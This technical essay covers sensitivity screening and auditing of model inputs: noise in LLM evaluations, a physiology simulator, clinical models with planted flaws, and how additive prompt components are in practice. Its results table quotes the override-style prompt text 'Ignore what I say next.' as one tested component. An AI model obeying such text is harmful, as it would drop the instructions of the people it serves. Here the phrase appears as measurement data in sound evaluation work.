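Suppose a model passes half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The overall pass rate is 50%, and a single call on a random question has variance 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between questions and 0.09 from randomness in the answers. If each run uses new questions, the noise variance of an elementary effect is 0.5/n, where n is the number of calls per run. If every run uses the same questions, it is 0.18/n. At ten calls per run, reusing the questions lowers the σ of an inert input from 22 percentage points to 13.

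Messing's figures allow a more realistic estimate. On MMLU, the variance between repeated calls was 0.028, and the total variance from all sources was about 0.14 for a single model and temperature. With 200 questions asked once each, an inert component would therefore have a σ of about 3.7 points if every run drew new questions and 1.7 points if all runs shared them.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares many pairs of models on shared questions. The variance of the difference between two models was usually close to the variance implied by one model's accuracy alone, and it would be about twice that with separate questions. Most of the remaining variance typically came from randomness in the answers, which sharing questions cannot remove. Two versions of a prompt sent to one model probably have more in common than two different models, so an auditor may gain more from sharing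 questions.

Runs that share the same questions need a different noise estimate. The formula p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1) includes the differences between questions, which cancel when one run is compared with another, so subtracting it removes too much. In the invented example with 200 questions per run, the real noise in an elementary effect is 3 points, but the formula gives about 5. An interacting input with a true σ of 4 would have a measured variance of 4² + 3² = 25. Subtracting 5² = 25 would leave nothing, so the input would look additive.

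A correct estimate requires asking at least some questions twice with the same prompt. Xie and colleagues asked each of their 200 mathematics problems once per run, which gives each run's score but no direct measure of its noise. An auditor can repeat a few runs in full and apply their average within-question variance to the other runs, provided the pass rates are similar.

The results also apply only to the chosen questions. If a component helps with some questions and harms others, a different set would give a different μ, and adding trajectories on the same set does not reduce this uncertainty. An alternative is to draw a new set for each trajectory and keep it fixed within that trajectory. The set's difficulty still cancels in every effect, and μ averages over more questions, but σ then includes differences between question sets as well as between backgrounds.

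### More trajectories or more calls per run

With a fixed number of calls, making more calls per run leaves fewer trajectories. The estimate of μ has variance (σ² + 2s²/n)/r, where σ² is the variance of the input's effect across trajectories, s² is the variance of repeated answers to the same query, n is the number of calls per run and r is the number of trajectories. Increasing n reduces only the second term, while increasing r reduces both, so the best plan for estimating μ uses as few calls per run as possible.

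The best plan for estimating σ² uses a moderate number of calls per run, because the true spread of the effects is hard to estimate from a few very noisy effects or from two or three precise ones. If the noise variance is well estimated, the standard error of the σ² estimate is smallest at about 2s²/σ² calls per run, where the noise variance in an elementary effect equals σ². The table compares four plans that each use 10,500 calls on twenty inputs, for a pass rate near 50% and an input whose true σ is 10 points.

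| Trajectories | Calls per run | Standard error of μ | Standard error of σ², as a share of its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 3.5 points | 121% |
| 20 | 25 | 3.9 points | 97% |
| 10 | 50 | 4.5 points | 94% |
| 5 | 100 | 5.5 points | 106% |

Twenty trajectories estimate σ² almost as well as ten. They are the better choice because they also estimate μ better and are less likely to miss an effect that appears only in rare backgrounds. But even the best plan leaves an error about as large as σ² itself. If using the same questions throughout cuts s² from 0.25 to 0.09, as in the invented example, the error with twenty trajectories falls from 97% to 56%. Ten thousand calls are therefore enough to find components with large average effects, but hardly enough to classify twenty components as additive or interacting when the interactions are this large.

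Within a run, new questions are usually worth more than repeated calls on old ones, because they average out the differences between questions as well as the randomness of the answers. Messing compared ways of spending the same budget on MMLU and concluded that asking every question three times wasted two-thirds of the calls. Repeats are still necessary for measuring the noise, but a small pilot can provide them. He estimates that 180 calls (30 questions in two wordings, each asked three times) can identify the largest source of variance for less than a dollar. Even larger pilots can be inaccurate, though. One with 4,050 calls predicted the uncertainty of the full experiment to within 6% for choices between two responses, but underestimated it by about 26% for ratings on the five-point scale.

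Replicates also create false confidence if the auditor treats the variation between them as the only source of error. In one of Messing's simulations, an evaluator used a single wording, judge and temperature, and calculated 95% confidence intervals from the spread between questions. The intervals contained the true value 42% of the time with 20 questions but 7% with 2,000, because they narrowed around the result of one arbitrary set-up. Confidence intervals for μ in a screening audit should therefore come from the spread between trajectories, which reflects both the backgrounds and the noise.

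Researchers who work with random simulations have faced the same choices. The tutorial for GAMA, a simulation platform, advises users to measure how much an epidemic model's output varies with the random seed, and to choose the number of repeats, before starting any sensitivity analysis. However, most extensions of Morris's method assume that repeating a query gives the same output. The main exception is the 2018 work of Shi and Chen, whose rules for dividing a fixed budget performed well in their numerical tests.

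Sequential bifurcation, which tests inputs in groups and splits the groups that matter, has a longer record with random outputs. *Top-m Factor Screening for Stochastic Simulation* (Shi, Xie and Wan, 2023) averages repeated outputs and allows the noise variance to depend on the settings. Its procedure searches for a chosen number of the largest main effects, so the user doesn't have to set thresholds. One version gives more runs to groups that may still have the largest effect. But the user must know in advance whether each input raises or lowers the output, since opposite effects would cancel within a group. The procedure also pairs each run with one in which every input has the opposite setting, so that pairwise interactions cancel out of the estimates, whereas an auditor looking for interactions needs to keep them in.

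Pass/fail outputs have received little attention. Li (2011), in *Simulation Factor Screen in Binary Response Models*, developed a screening procedure for simulations with two possible outcomes because, according to the thesis, none existed. The procedure combines a sequential factorial design with modified sequential bifurcation.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

Even without noise, a pass rate cannot rise above 100%, so components that help tend to add less when the rate is already high. A common way to remove this ceiling is to use log-odds, the logarithm of the pass rate divided by the failure rate. Suppose two components each add exactly 1 to the log-odds, regardless of the other. The table shows the result in percentage points for four starting pass rates.

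| Neither | One | Both | First adds | Second adds | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 7.2 | 15.0 | +7.8 |
| 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 0 |
| 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 23.1 | 15.0 | −8.1 |
| 90.0% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 6.1 | 2.5 | −3.6 |

The components are additive in log-odds in every row, but in percentage points they seem to strengthen each other near the bottom of the range and weaken each other near the top. A screen of a model that already passes 90% of the questions could therefore show interactions among all its helpful components only because the pass rate has little room to rise.

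Some interactions persist on every scale that gives higher pass rates higher numbers. The worked example from the first section raises the pass rate without the step-by-step instruction and lowers it with the instruction. Every such scale preserves those directions, so rescaling cannot make the component additive. An effect that changes sign between backgrounds is therefore the strongest evidence of interaction, provided the change is larger than the noise. An auditor should report these cases separately from effects that only change in size.

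Percentage points suit an audit concerned with consequences. If each wrong answer costs a customer the same amount, a component that prevents six failures per hundred queries is worth more than one that prevents two, whatever the reason for the difference. Percentage points also remain defined at 0% and 100%, and the noise corrections above apply to them directly.

The case for log-odds is strongest when failures are rare. Going from 98% to 99% adds only one percentage point but halves the number of failures. An additive effect in log-odds may also carry over better to an easier or harder set of questions, because it isn't tied to one starting rate. However, log-odds are infinite when a run passes or fails every call. With a true pass rate of 90% and ten calls, that happens in about 35% of runs. The usual fix, adding half a pass and half a failure to every run, introduces a bias that depends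 on the number of calls per run.

Averaging over questions can also make additive components appear to interact. Suppose half the questions start at log-odds of +3 and the other half at −3, and each component adds 1 to every question. The overall pass rate rises from 50% to 55.1% with one component and to 63.1% with both. In log-odds, the first component raises the overall rate by 0.20 and the second by 0.33, although each adds the same amount to every question. To avoid this, the auditor would have to fit a model with a separate starting level for each question instead of converting the overall pass rate.

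Log-odds can also make interactions larger. Messing analysed safety judgments on both scales, using data in which judges rated 94% of responses safe. The interaction between judge and item, meaning disagreement between judges about particular items, made up 44.2% of the variance in probabilities and 87.0% in log-odds. Near 0% and 100%, small differences in probability become large differences in log-odds. He considers probabilities adequate when rates lie between 30% and 70%, and recommends checking the results in log-odds when rates are extreme. For most audits, it makes sense to classify inputs in percentage points and use log-odds to check whether an interaction is only a ceiling effect.

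Setting the temperature to zero reduces noise, but it also changes the scale on which effects are measured. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model answers a one-word question correctly 38% of the time with neither of two components, 62% with either one and 82% with both. The first component added raises accuracy by about 24 points and the second by about 20, so the two are nearly additive. At temperature zero, if only two answers are possible, the model always gives the more probable one. It is always wrong with neither component and always right with one or both, so the first component adds 100 points and the second adds none. Averaging over many questions makes these jumps smaller, but an auditor who uses temperature zero to save calls may still find different interactions from the ones the company's customers encounter.

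## What have query-only audits found on models with numeric inputs?

Many numeric models return the same output for identical queries, so an auditor can screen them without correcting for noise. A Morris screen of a physiology simulator usually gave a stable answer about which input was most influential, but missed that input in several cases where too many runs failed. A query-only audit of clinical prediction models found nearly all the large flaws researchers had planted. The Morris screen was less reliable at ranking the remaining inputs and at telling additive inputs from interacting ones, partly because some runs fail and changing one input at a time can create impossible cases.

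### A Morris screen of a physiology simulator

Pulse is an open-source program that simulates a patient's circulation and breathing, and its maintainers say they have done no formal sensitivity analysis. In *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes*, Nanini, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) screened seven settings that users control, such as heart rate, breathing rate and the share of oxygen in the inhaled air. They fixed the core design and main analysis before collecting data. They used four levels per setting and 20 trajectories, which required 160 simulations. They ran the same 160 combinations of settings in each of eight *cells* (a male and a female body, each at four levels of lung damage), for 1,280 simulations in total, and recorded six outputs.

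A few inputs had most of the influence. In the median combination of cell and output, the top three of the seven inputs accounted for 93% of the summed μ* (mean absolute effect). If all seven had been equally influential, any three would have accounted for 43%. The lowest shares, 66% to 73%, were for blood gases in the most damaged lungs.

An automatic check flagged 617 simulation runs, nearly half the total. It flagged a run if Pulse rejected a setting, the calculation failed, an output was implausible or the outputs had not settled. The researchers calculated an elementary effect only if neither run in the pair was flagged. Most runs belong to two pairs, so the flags ruled out 666 of the 1,120 possible effects.

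This rule keeps invalid outputs out of the averages, but it can hide the most influential input. In three of the eight cells, every change to the oxygen share involved a flagged run, so that input has no μ* there. When the researchers also kept runs whose only problem was unsettled outputs, the oxygen share became the most influential input for both measures of blood oxygen in all three cells. Some flagged runs were not faulty. A healthy patient with plenty of oxygen has a blood saturation of 100%, which triggered a check meant to catch calculations stuck at a limit.

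An auditor of an AI model faces the same problem when the model refuses a query or gives an answer that the grader can't read. Dropping those runs could hide the effect of the input that causes refusals. It is safer to treat the refusal rate as a separate output and to report how many effects each input lost.

Missing pairs also make σ unreliable. Indices for top-three inputs used a median of only 7 of the 20 possible effects. Nine indices used a single effect, which always gives a σ of zero, so these inputs would look perfectly additive.

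The researchers counted an input as nonlinear or interacting if its σ/μ* ratio was at least 0.6. Of the 144 top-three entries, 72 reached this threshold, but only 23 had a 95% confidence interval entirely at or above it. Those 23 included all seven inputs, so departures from additivity were common, but the researchers could not tell from the ratio whether curvature or interactions caused them. They had planned to follow up the inputs above the threshold with Sobol' indices, but did not because this would have taken 6,144 more runs and they had set a maximum of 1,500.

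They also repeated one cell with a new random sample. The top input stayed the same for all six outputs, but the top three did for only four. The ratio for the effect of the oxygen share on blood oxygen fell from 0.67 to 0.55, crossing the limit. Twenty trajectories were therefore enough to find the most influential input in this cell, but not to settle the full ranking or every input's class.

The calculation broke down in 20 simulations, all of which used the male body. Lowering that body's blood volume prevented all 20 failures.

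### Checking the ranking with SHAP

Nanini and colleagues checked their rankings with SHAP, which divides each of a model's predictions among its inputs by averaging what each input contributes when added to different combinations of the others. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the 663 unflagged runs to predict Pulse's outputs, then applied SHAP to the forest. With all cells pooled, the top-three lists from the two methods shared 17 of 18 places. Lists of three inputs chosen at random from the seven would share about 8.

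Morris's method changes an input and measures how Pulse responds, whereas SHAP, as used here, summarises how a surrogate's predictions vary across the runs that passed the checks.

Suppose an output rises linearly by 10 points over an input's range, and the surrogate reproduces this perfectly. Every elementary effect is 10. If the surviving runs are spread evenly across the four levels, the mean absolute SHAP value is 3.3. If only runs at the two lower levels survive, it falls to 1.7, although the simulator hasn't changed. Morris's method would then have no usable pairs of runs, because each step connects a lower level to an upper one.

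The agreement shows that the rankings don't depend much on the formula for μ*. It is weaker evidence that the rankings are right about Pulse, because both methods used the same surviving runs and could miss the same input. Within single cells, the top three inputs matched completely in 23 of 48 cases. Those matches are partly an artifact of SHAP returning the same three inputs in all eight cells for three of the six outputs. The comparison also leaves out σ, so it doesn't test whether Morris's method separates additive inputs from interacting ones.

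### Planted flaws in clinical prediction models

The right answer for Pulse is unknown. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, created known answers by planting flaws. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death, or death or dependency, from 25 patient characteristics. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks. The researchers then made three flawed copies of each, for 32 models in total, by adding one of these changes to the predicted log-odds:

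- **A subgroup error** lowered the log-odds by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions. This would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- **A reversed effect** made an established risk factor, such as age or drowsiness, lower the predicted risk instead of raising it.
- **An artificial step** added or subtracted 1 above some value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke began.

The auditor, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, could run code and request predictions but could not see the models or the planted layer. It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to detecting 23 of 24 flawed models, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99%. The auditor missed only the model with the smallest reversal.

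A script without a language model found all 24. Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, while the language model had to rely on its own knowledge of those factors. The language model's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well either would find an unexpected kind.

The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check against the audited model, 655 (60%) failed. In 412 of these, the effect existed but was smaller than the cut-off of 0.25 in log-odds, and in another 79 it held for at least 5% of patients but not on average. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, did not match the audited model's behaviour.

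Liu and Yang did not use Morris's method, which would reveal some of the flaws more clearly than others. Reversing the effect of a present/absent risk factor changes the sign of all its elementary effects but leaves μ* and σ unchanged. The usual plot would look normal, so the auditor has to compare the sign of μ with medical knowledge. An artificial step can look like a steeper straight line. If the auditor scales age by percentile and uses four levels, both possible moves cross any step between the 33rd and 67th percentiles, so the step adds the same amount to each of age's elementary effects and leaves σ unchanged. A subgroup error would raise the σ of the inputs that define the subgroup, but finding the subgroup would take more queries.

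The study also suggests that most of the variation in these models' predictions is additive in log-odds. An approximation with 42 terms, only two of them interactions, explained 95.9% of the variation on average. The language model's approximations explained 97.6% but had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two inputs. An approximation with a high overall fit can still be seriously wrong for a small group of patients.

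The study doesn't show how few queries such an audit needs. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 uses of the code tool, but each use could request predictions for many invented patients at once.

### True of the model, true of patients

Liu and Yang also asked the language model for unexpected relationships in the models. For the eight clean models, it listed 601 relationships that were not already established in medicine. Of these, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of inputs. A conventional regression scan of the training data produced a shorter list of its strongest candidates, of which 28% held. After the researchers removed relationships that the training data did not support, the rates were similar, at 33% for the language model and 30% for the scan.

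These figures measure something different from the 96%. Queries can check whether a model predicts a higher risk for a certain group, but checking whether the group really has a higher risk requires data on patients. If a model has learned noise, an accurate description of the model will include that noise, which may be the most important finding for an auditor. Similarly, the Pulse study maps how the simulator responds but doesn't test whether real patients respond that way.

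### Morris sensitivity as an explanation tool

Software libraries offer Morris's method for explaining machine-learning models. InterpretML's *Morris Sensitivity Analysis* demonstrates it on a breast-cancer classifier and recommends it for deciding which inputs to analyze further. Salesforce's *Morris sensitivity analysis* documents a similar tool that accepts only continuous inputs, and its example deletes the categorical ones before training the model. An auditor of prompt components would therefore have to adapt that tool.

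In *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*, Aldeia and de França (2024) compared Morris sensitivity with other explanation methods on 100 physics equations. They generated data from each equation, trained ten kinds of model on it, and compared each method's explanation of the trained model with its explanation of the true equation.

For random forests, Morris sensitivity took a median of 0.4 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values and measures the loss of accuracy. SHAP took 111 seconds, and SAGE, a related method that measures each input's contribution to accuracy, took 52 minutes.

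The quality results are harder to interpret because even random importances scored high. The researchers used cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of importances have the same proportions. Morris sensitivity had a median of at least 0.98 for every kind of model, but random importances scored between 0.80 and 0.90. On a measure that also counts errors in size, Morris sensitivity's results depended more on the trained model's accuracy than the other methods' results did. This isn't necessarily a fault for an auditor, because a faithful explanation of a model that has learned the wrong equation should differ from an explanation of the right one.

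The benchmark defines Morris sensitivity as the mean of the signed elementary effects, so effects of opposite sign can cancel. It also omits σ, so it can't classify inputs as negligible, additive or interacting.

### Changes that create impossible cases

In the stroke models, changing one input at a time can easily produce an impossible case. One input records whether a patient is drowsy and another whether the patient is unconscious, and at most one can be true. Four more inputs record the type of stroke, and again at most one can be true. Another two record whether the patient had a brain scan and whether the scan showed damage, so the second can be true only if the first is. These eight inputs have 256 combinations, but only 45 describe a possible patient.

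An ordinary Morris trajectory can't avoid combining stroke types, because it switches each of the four once. If it starts with one type present, it ends with three. Merging the four into a single input with five options (no stroke or one of the four types) prevents this, as it does for incompatible prompt components.

Numeric inputs can also have limits of this kind. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) notes that realistic settings may leave parts of the input cube empty. Pulse requires diastolic blood pressure to be at most 75% of systolic, so Nanini and colleagues lowered the diastolic value in runs that would have broken this rule. As a result, 9 of the 20 diastolic steps were shorter than the formula assumed, and in 8 of the 140 steps a change in systolic pressure also changed the diastolic value. When they divided by the actual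 step lengths, the μ* of diastolic pressure rose by a median factor of 2.4. Systolic pressure remained the most important input for average arterial pressure in every cell, so the main result held, but the original analysis had understated the importance of diastolic pressure.

Even when every combination of inputs is possible, some may be so rare that a model had no examples to learn from. Hooker and Mentch (2019) show possible consequences in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. They simulated ten inputs, nine of which had purely additive effects on an outcome, and gave two of those nine a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance ranked these two above others with equal true effects for random forests and neural networks, but not for linear models. In a simpler test, the outcome depended on only one of two correlated inputs, but away from the training data, the random forest's predictions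 also changed with the irrelevant input.

Morris's method makes similar changes, so it could class that irrelevant input as interacting. This would be true of the model but not of the process it was trained to predict. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour on such unrealistic inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation" and recommends restricting changes to realistic cases. This requires a second model to judge which cases are realistic, and that model also needs checking.

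Whether unrealistic queries matter depends on the audit question. If anyone can submit any combination of inputs, an audit for misuse or faulty data entry should include unrealistic ones, because the model's responses to them are part of its behaviour. If the audit is about the model's behaviour on actual patients or customers, those responses can distort the averages and produce interactions that would not appear in any real case.

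*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared two versions of Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates. The interventional version breaks the correlations between inputs, much as Morris's method does, and the observational version preserves them. In a loan model, changing the inputs that the interventional version ranked highest lowered an applicant's predicted risk of default much faster than changing those that the observational version ranked highest. In a simulated search for genes that affect drug response, the observational version found more of the true causes, because it shared credit among correlated genes.

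The choice matters especially in audits for discrimination. Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcode, which carries much of the same information. Changing ethnicity while holding postcode fixed has no effect, so Morris's method correctly classes ethnicity as negligible, even though the model's decisions may differ sharply between ethnic groups. Chen and colleagues show the same mechanism with health data: they left body mass index out of a model that predicts death, and the observational version still gave it importance because it was correlated with the inputs the model did use. To detect such indirect effects, the auditor has to compare the model's outputs for realistic cases from each group.

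Some extensions of Morris's method let other inputs move along with the one being changed. *On dependency models and dependent generalized sensitivity indices* (2021) describes functions that represent how the other inputs depend on a chosen one. Researchers can use these functions to define *dependent elementary effects*. These effects avoid many unrealistic cases, but each combines the input's own effect with those of the inputs that move with it. An auditor also needs to know how the inputs vary together, and can't learn this by querying the model. An auditor with a sample of real cases can start from those cases, mark every change that produces an impossible case, and calculate μ and σ with and without the marked changes.

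## How additive are the effects of prompt components in practice?

In the two experiments that varied the most prompt components at once, the components' average effects typically explained about three quarters of the variation in the output. The remaining quarter is enough to make a typical component's effect vary widely depending on how the other components are set. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run Morris trajectories on prompt components, so the evidence comes from other designs. Some of these cover enough combinations to estimate roughly what a Morris screen would have found.

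### All 8,192 prompts for one sum

The most complete experiment is the "3+2=" study by Lauziere and colleagues, which tested every combination of ten worked examples, five of them wrong, and one slot for a short text. It used two small models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each combination, the researchers divided the probability that the model's next token was "5" by the same probability for the bare query. The tables below convert these ratios back to probabilities.

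| | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "5" after the bare query | 38% | 22% |
| Average over all 8,192 prompts | 40% | 52% |
| Variance explained by main effects | 72% | 76% |
| Variance explained after adding interactions among examples | 84.6% | 80.2% |

(The last two rows give adjusted R², which includes a small deduction for the number of terms.)

In most regressions, the unexplained variance is a mixture of interaction and noise. Here it is almost pure interaction. The researchers read each probability directly from the model instead of sampling an answer, so repeating a query would change the result only by rounding error. They ran every combination, so no sampling error comes from the choice of prompts. Each text in the slot also has its own coefficient, which rules out curvature. Interactions therefore account for about 28% of the variance for Mistral-7B and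 24% for GPT-OSS-20B. (The p-values in the study treat this remainder as random error, so they don't have their usual meaning.)

Because the design is complete, the regression coefficients are also exact values of μ, the mean elementary effect, for uniform backgrounds. Some of them are, in percentage points:

| Component | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| A single underscore | −1 | −5 |
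| "Pretend you're a math expert." | +2 | −67 |
| "Ignore what I say next." | +3 | −64 |
| "To do addition, add the two numbers." | +7 | +3 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | +5 | +2 |
| 0+1=1 | −1 | +12 |
| 2+3=5 | +9 | +3 |
| 1+3=2 | −17 | −16 |
| 2+2=3 | −22 | −3 |

The instructions often had effects unrelated to their meaning. Telling Mistral-7B to subtract helped it almost as much as telling it to add. Two texts nearly eliminated "5" as GPT-OSS-20B's next token. Both are requests addressed to the model, so it may have begun its reply with words instead of a digit, which counts as a failure.

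Those two texts also explain why GPT-OSS-20B looks so additive. The choice of text in the slot accounts for about 63% of its total variance. The main effects of all ten examples together account for only 12%, half as much as the interactions. For Mistral-7B, the slot accounts for 2% and the examples' main effects for 70%. Models with similar values of R² can therefore differ greatly in where their variance comes from, and adding one or two disastrous components to a list can raise R² without making the other components any more additive.

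The additive model also badly overestimates the probability of "5" for the simplest prompt, the bare query. It predicts 61% with Mistral-7B and 73% with GPT-OSS-20B, but the actual figures are 38% and 22%. Prompts with few examples are rare in a uniform sample, so the regression can fit them poorly without lowering its R² much.

### Which components interacted

Lauziere and colleagues used two methods to look for interactions among two, three or four examples. The first was a penalised regression, which shrinks weak terms to zero, and it produced the figures in the first table. The second was forward selection, which adds terms step by step and keeps those that pass a significance test. The models built by forward selection explained 86.1% of the variance for Mistral-7B and 77.9% for GPT-OSS-20B.

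Forward selection kept 19 pairs of examples for Mistral-7B and 21 for GPT-OSS-20B. All but one in each model included a wrong example, compared with 78% expected from random pairs. Two wrong examples usually did less harm together than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction was positive for 7 of 9 such pairs in GPT-OSS-20B. The study reports 11 of 14 for Mistral-7B, but that count can't be right because five wrong examples form only ten pairs. The largest reported case is "1+0=2" with "2+2=3" in Mistral-7B, whose coefficient corresponds to a mixed difference of +22 points when the other examples are absent. The smaller combined harm may be partly a floor effect, since a probability that is already low has little room to fall.

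Interactions among examples account for nearly half of what the main effects missed in Mistral-7B, but only about a sixth in GPT-OSS-20B. The regressions had no terms for interactions between an example and a text in the slot, but GPT-OSS-20B must have some interactions of this kind. With "Pretend you're a math expert." in the slot, the probability of "5" averages only 3.8%. Half of these prompts contain the wrong example "1+3=2". Even if the probability were zero in that half, it could average only 7.7% in the other half, so the example lowers the probability by at most 7.7 points when this text is in the slot. Over all prompts, the example lowers the probability by an average of 16 points.

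### Why three quarters is not enough

A high R² shows that an additive formula predicts most of the output's variation, but Morris's classes describe single inputs. The expansion for present/absent inputs from the section on discrete inputs connects the two. Suppose all components have equally large main effects, and all interactions are between pairs and spread evenly. Each pair's interaction then adds to the σ of both its members, which gives

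σ/|μ| = √(2(1 − R²)/R²)

| Variance explained by main effects | σ/\|μ\| for each component |
|---|---|
| 54% | 1.31 |
| 75% | 0.82 |
| 93% | 0.39 |
| 99.5% | 0.10 |

When main effects explain 75% of the variance, every component is clearly interacting. If a component's effects are roughly normally distributed, they have the opposite sign to their average in about one background in nine. Main effects would have to explain 99.5% of the variance to meet Garcia Sanchez and colleagues' limit of 0.1 for an almost linear input, and more than that if there were interactions among three or more components.

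The "3+2=" experiment allows a more direct estimate. Every interaction in it involves at least one example, because the slot holds at most one text at a time. The examples must therefore have a typical (root-mean-square) σ of at least 6.5 points for Mistral-7B, where their typical μ is 10 points, and at least 11 points for GPT-OSS-20B, where their typical μ is 8 points.

A Morris screen would probably class most of the wrong examples as interacting in both models. In GPT-OSS-20B, it would also class at least some correct examples as interacting, because 11 of the 21 pairs that forward selection kept combine a correct example with a wrong one. The slot as a whole is also interacting in GPT-OSS-20B, as the calculation above shows. Texts with a small μ, such as the underscore in Mistral-7B, could be negligible, or they could help in some prompts and harm in others. The published coefficients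 don't distinguish between these two cases.

### Many small cues

Additivity might be easier to find among components that are irrelevant to the question. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) tested this on 16 open-weight models by placing irrelevant text before a question with two possible answers, such as whether the model prefers the number 5 or 7. The text was a list of ten animals, a block of technical metadata, or a short story with varying paraphrases or typos. For each of 12 pairings of text and question, they drew 12,000 random versions, measured the model's log-odds for the two answers, and fitted a coefficient to each option in each position.

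On prompts not used for fitting, the additive model explained a median of about 75% of the variance, with the middle 90% of cases between 54% and 93%. The true additive share is somewhat higher, because some of the unexplained variance comes from estimation error. The animal lists alone require estimating about 2,000 coefficients.

The resemblance to the "3+2=" result is partly a coincidence, because the two studies use different scales. Log-odds have no floor or ceiling, while the limits at 0 and 1 produce some interactions in probabilities. The cues were also weak, and small changes to a smooth function are nearly additive. Instructions and examples are more likely to interact, because they can repeat or contradict one another.

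In *Prompt Exploration with Prompt Regression*, Feffer, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed predicting the effect of a combination of prompt elements from results for the individual elements. An auditor would then need far fewer queries, though how many fewer depends on how much the elements overlap.

### Components that substitute for each other

Overlap is clearest in a study of instructions for classifying text. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) turned three codebooks that economists had written for human annotators into prompts. One task was to recognise promises in chat messages from an economic game. The other two were to judge how many steps ahead a player was thinking, in a voting game and in coordination games. An answer counted as correct if it matched a label that two human annotators had agreed on. Across all experiments, four models made about 703,000 classifications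 at temperature zero.

One experiment tested all four combinations of the codebook's text, either complete or cut to a one-line definition, and its worked examples, either present or absent. The table gives the accuracy of GPT 5.4, the strongest of the four models overall.

| Task | One line | Full text | One line and examples | Full text and examples | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
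| Promises | 73.2% | 74.2% | 89.8% | 88.2% | −2.6 |
| Voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.8% | 84.0% | −34.7 |
| Coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% | 70.0% | 81.7% | −19.7 |

In the voting game, the full text alone adds 34 points and the examples alone add 37, but once either is present, the other adds almost nothing. Both show the model what the categories mean, so either one is enough. Even if each condition had used different messages, the standard error of this mixed difference would be under 4 points, so noise can't explain the interaction.

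The two components are substitutes, in that each adds less when the other is present, whether effects are measured in accuracy or in log-odds. A ceiling accounts for some of the interaction, since additive effects would put accuracy in the voting game at 118.7%. But if the effects were additive in log-odds, the prompt with both components would reach 96%, and the observed accuracy was 84%. In the coordination games, the corresponding figures are 91% and 82%.

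The classification is different for the promises task. The full text raises accuracy by 1.0 point without examples and lowers it by 1.6 points with them, so an auditor would probably call it negligible. The examples add 16.6 points without the full text and 14.0 with it. These effects are close to additive, since the mixed difference of −2.6 is within about 1.3 standard errors of zero. This codebook also had the most examples of the three (21, compared with 13 and 5). Pooling the three tasks would hide these differences, and an auditor who tested only the promises task would wrongly discard the codebook's text.

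An interaction can also have opposite signs in different tasks. Çelebi and Penczynski turned on high-effort reasoning in GPT 5.4, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers. With one-line definitions, reasoning lowered accuracy by 11.5 points in the voting game and raised it by 19.7 points in the coordination games. With the full text, it made almost no difference in either. The mixed difference is therefore about +13 points in the voting game and −20 in the coordination games. Averaging over the two tasks would cancel most of this interaction.

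The study also varied background information in the voting game. When the prompt had only a one-line definition, a description of the experiment helped little or did harm unless the prompt also explained the underlying theory. With the full category definitions, neither the description nor the theory made much difference to the two larger models. This suggests a three-way interaction, because how the description and the theory combine depends on which definitions the prompt includes.

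Formatting changes come closer to being negligible. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the smaller of the two open-weight models, 6 of 12 formatting changes had a significant effect with a minimal prompt (4 positive, 2 negative), but none did when the prompt contained the full text. An auditor who tested formatting only with the full text would miss these effects. In prompts with the full text, giving the model a role never had a significant effect by itself for any of the four models.

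### Components that clash

Some components work worse together than their separate effects suggest. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) varied three parts of a request for Python code: the output format (plain code, JSON or XML), the role given to the model (none, developer or senior developer) and the pressure in the prompt (none, mild or a story about an emergency that threatened the user's job). The study tested all 27 combinations on 164 programming problems with five OpenAI models.

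To measure interaction, they added the three separate effects to the pass rate of the bare prompt and compared this prediction with the actual rate. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, combinations of all three constraints scored 3 to 12 percentage points below the prediction. The largest shortfall was 12.2 points, or 20 of the 164 problems, for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the senior role and mild pressure. The two GPT-4.1 models, which OpenAI had optimised for following instructions, were less affected. For o3-mini, a reasoning model, structured formats improved the results.

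The shortfall combines the interactions of all three pairs with any three-way interaction, so it doesn't show which components clash. The smaller shortfalls are also less certain than their consistency suggests. All eight calculations use the same pass rate for the bare prompt and count it twice, so if that rate happened to be 2 points too low, all eight interactions would look 4 points more negative. A shortfall of 3 points is only five problems, and each model answered each problem once per prompt. The shortfall of 12 points is much harder to explain by chance errors like these.

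If JSON interacts with the role in an older model but not in its successor, a classification made for one model may not hold for the next. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) found similar dependence on the model and the task. They crossed six open-weight models with three prompt styles (standard, role-play and step-by-step reasoning), with and without labelled examples, on four political science tasks. They concluded that interactions dominated main effects. No style was best throughout, and role-play and step-by-step reasoning each helped in some cases and did harm in others. These interactions are mainly between a prompt choice and the model or task, so they don't show that the components of one prompt interact with each other. An auditor of a single model would still need to account for differences between tasks.

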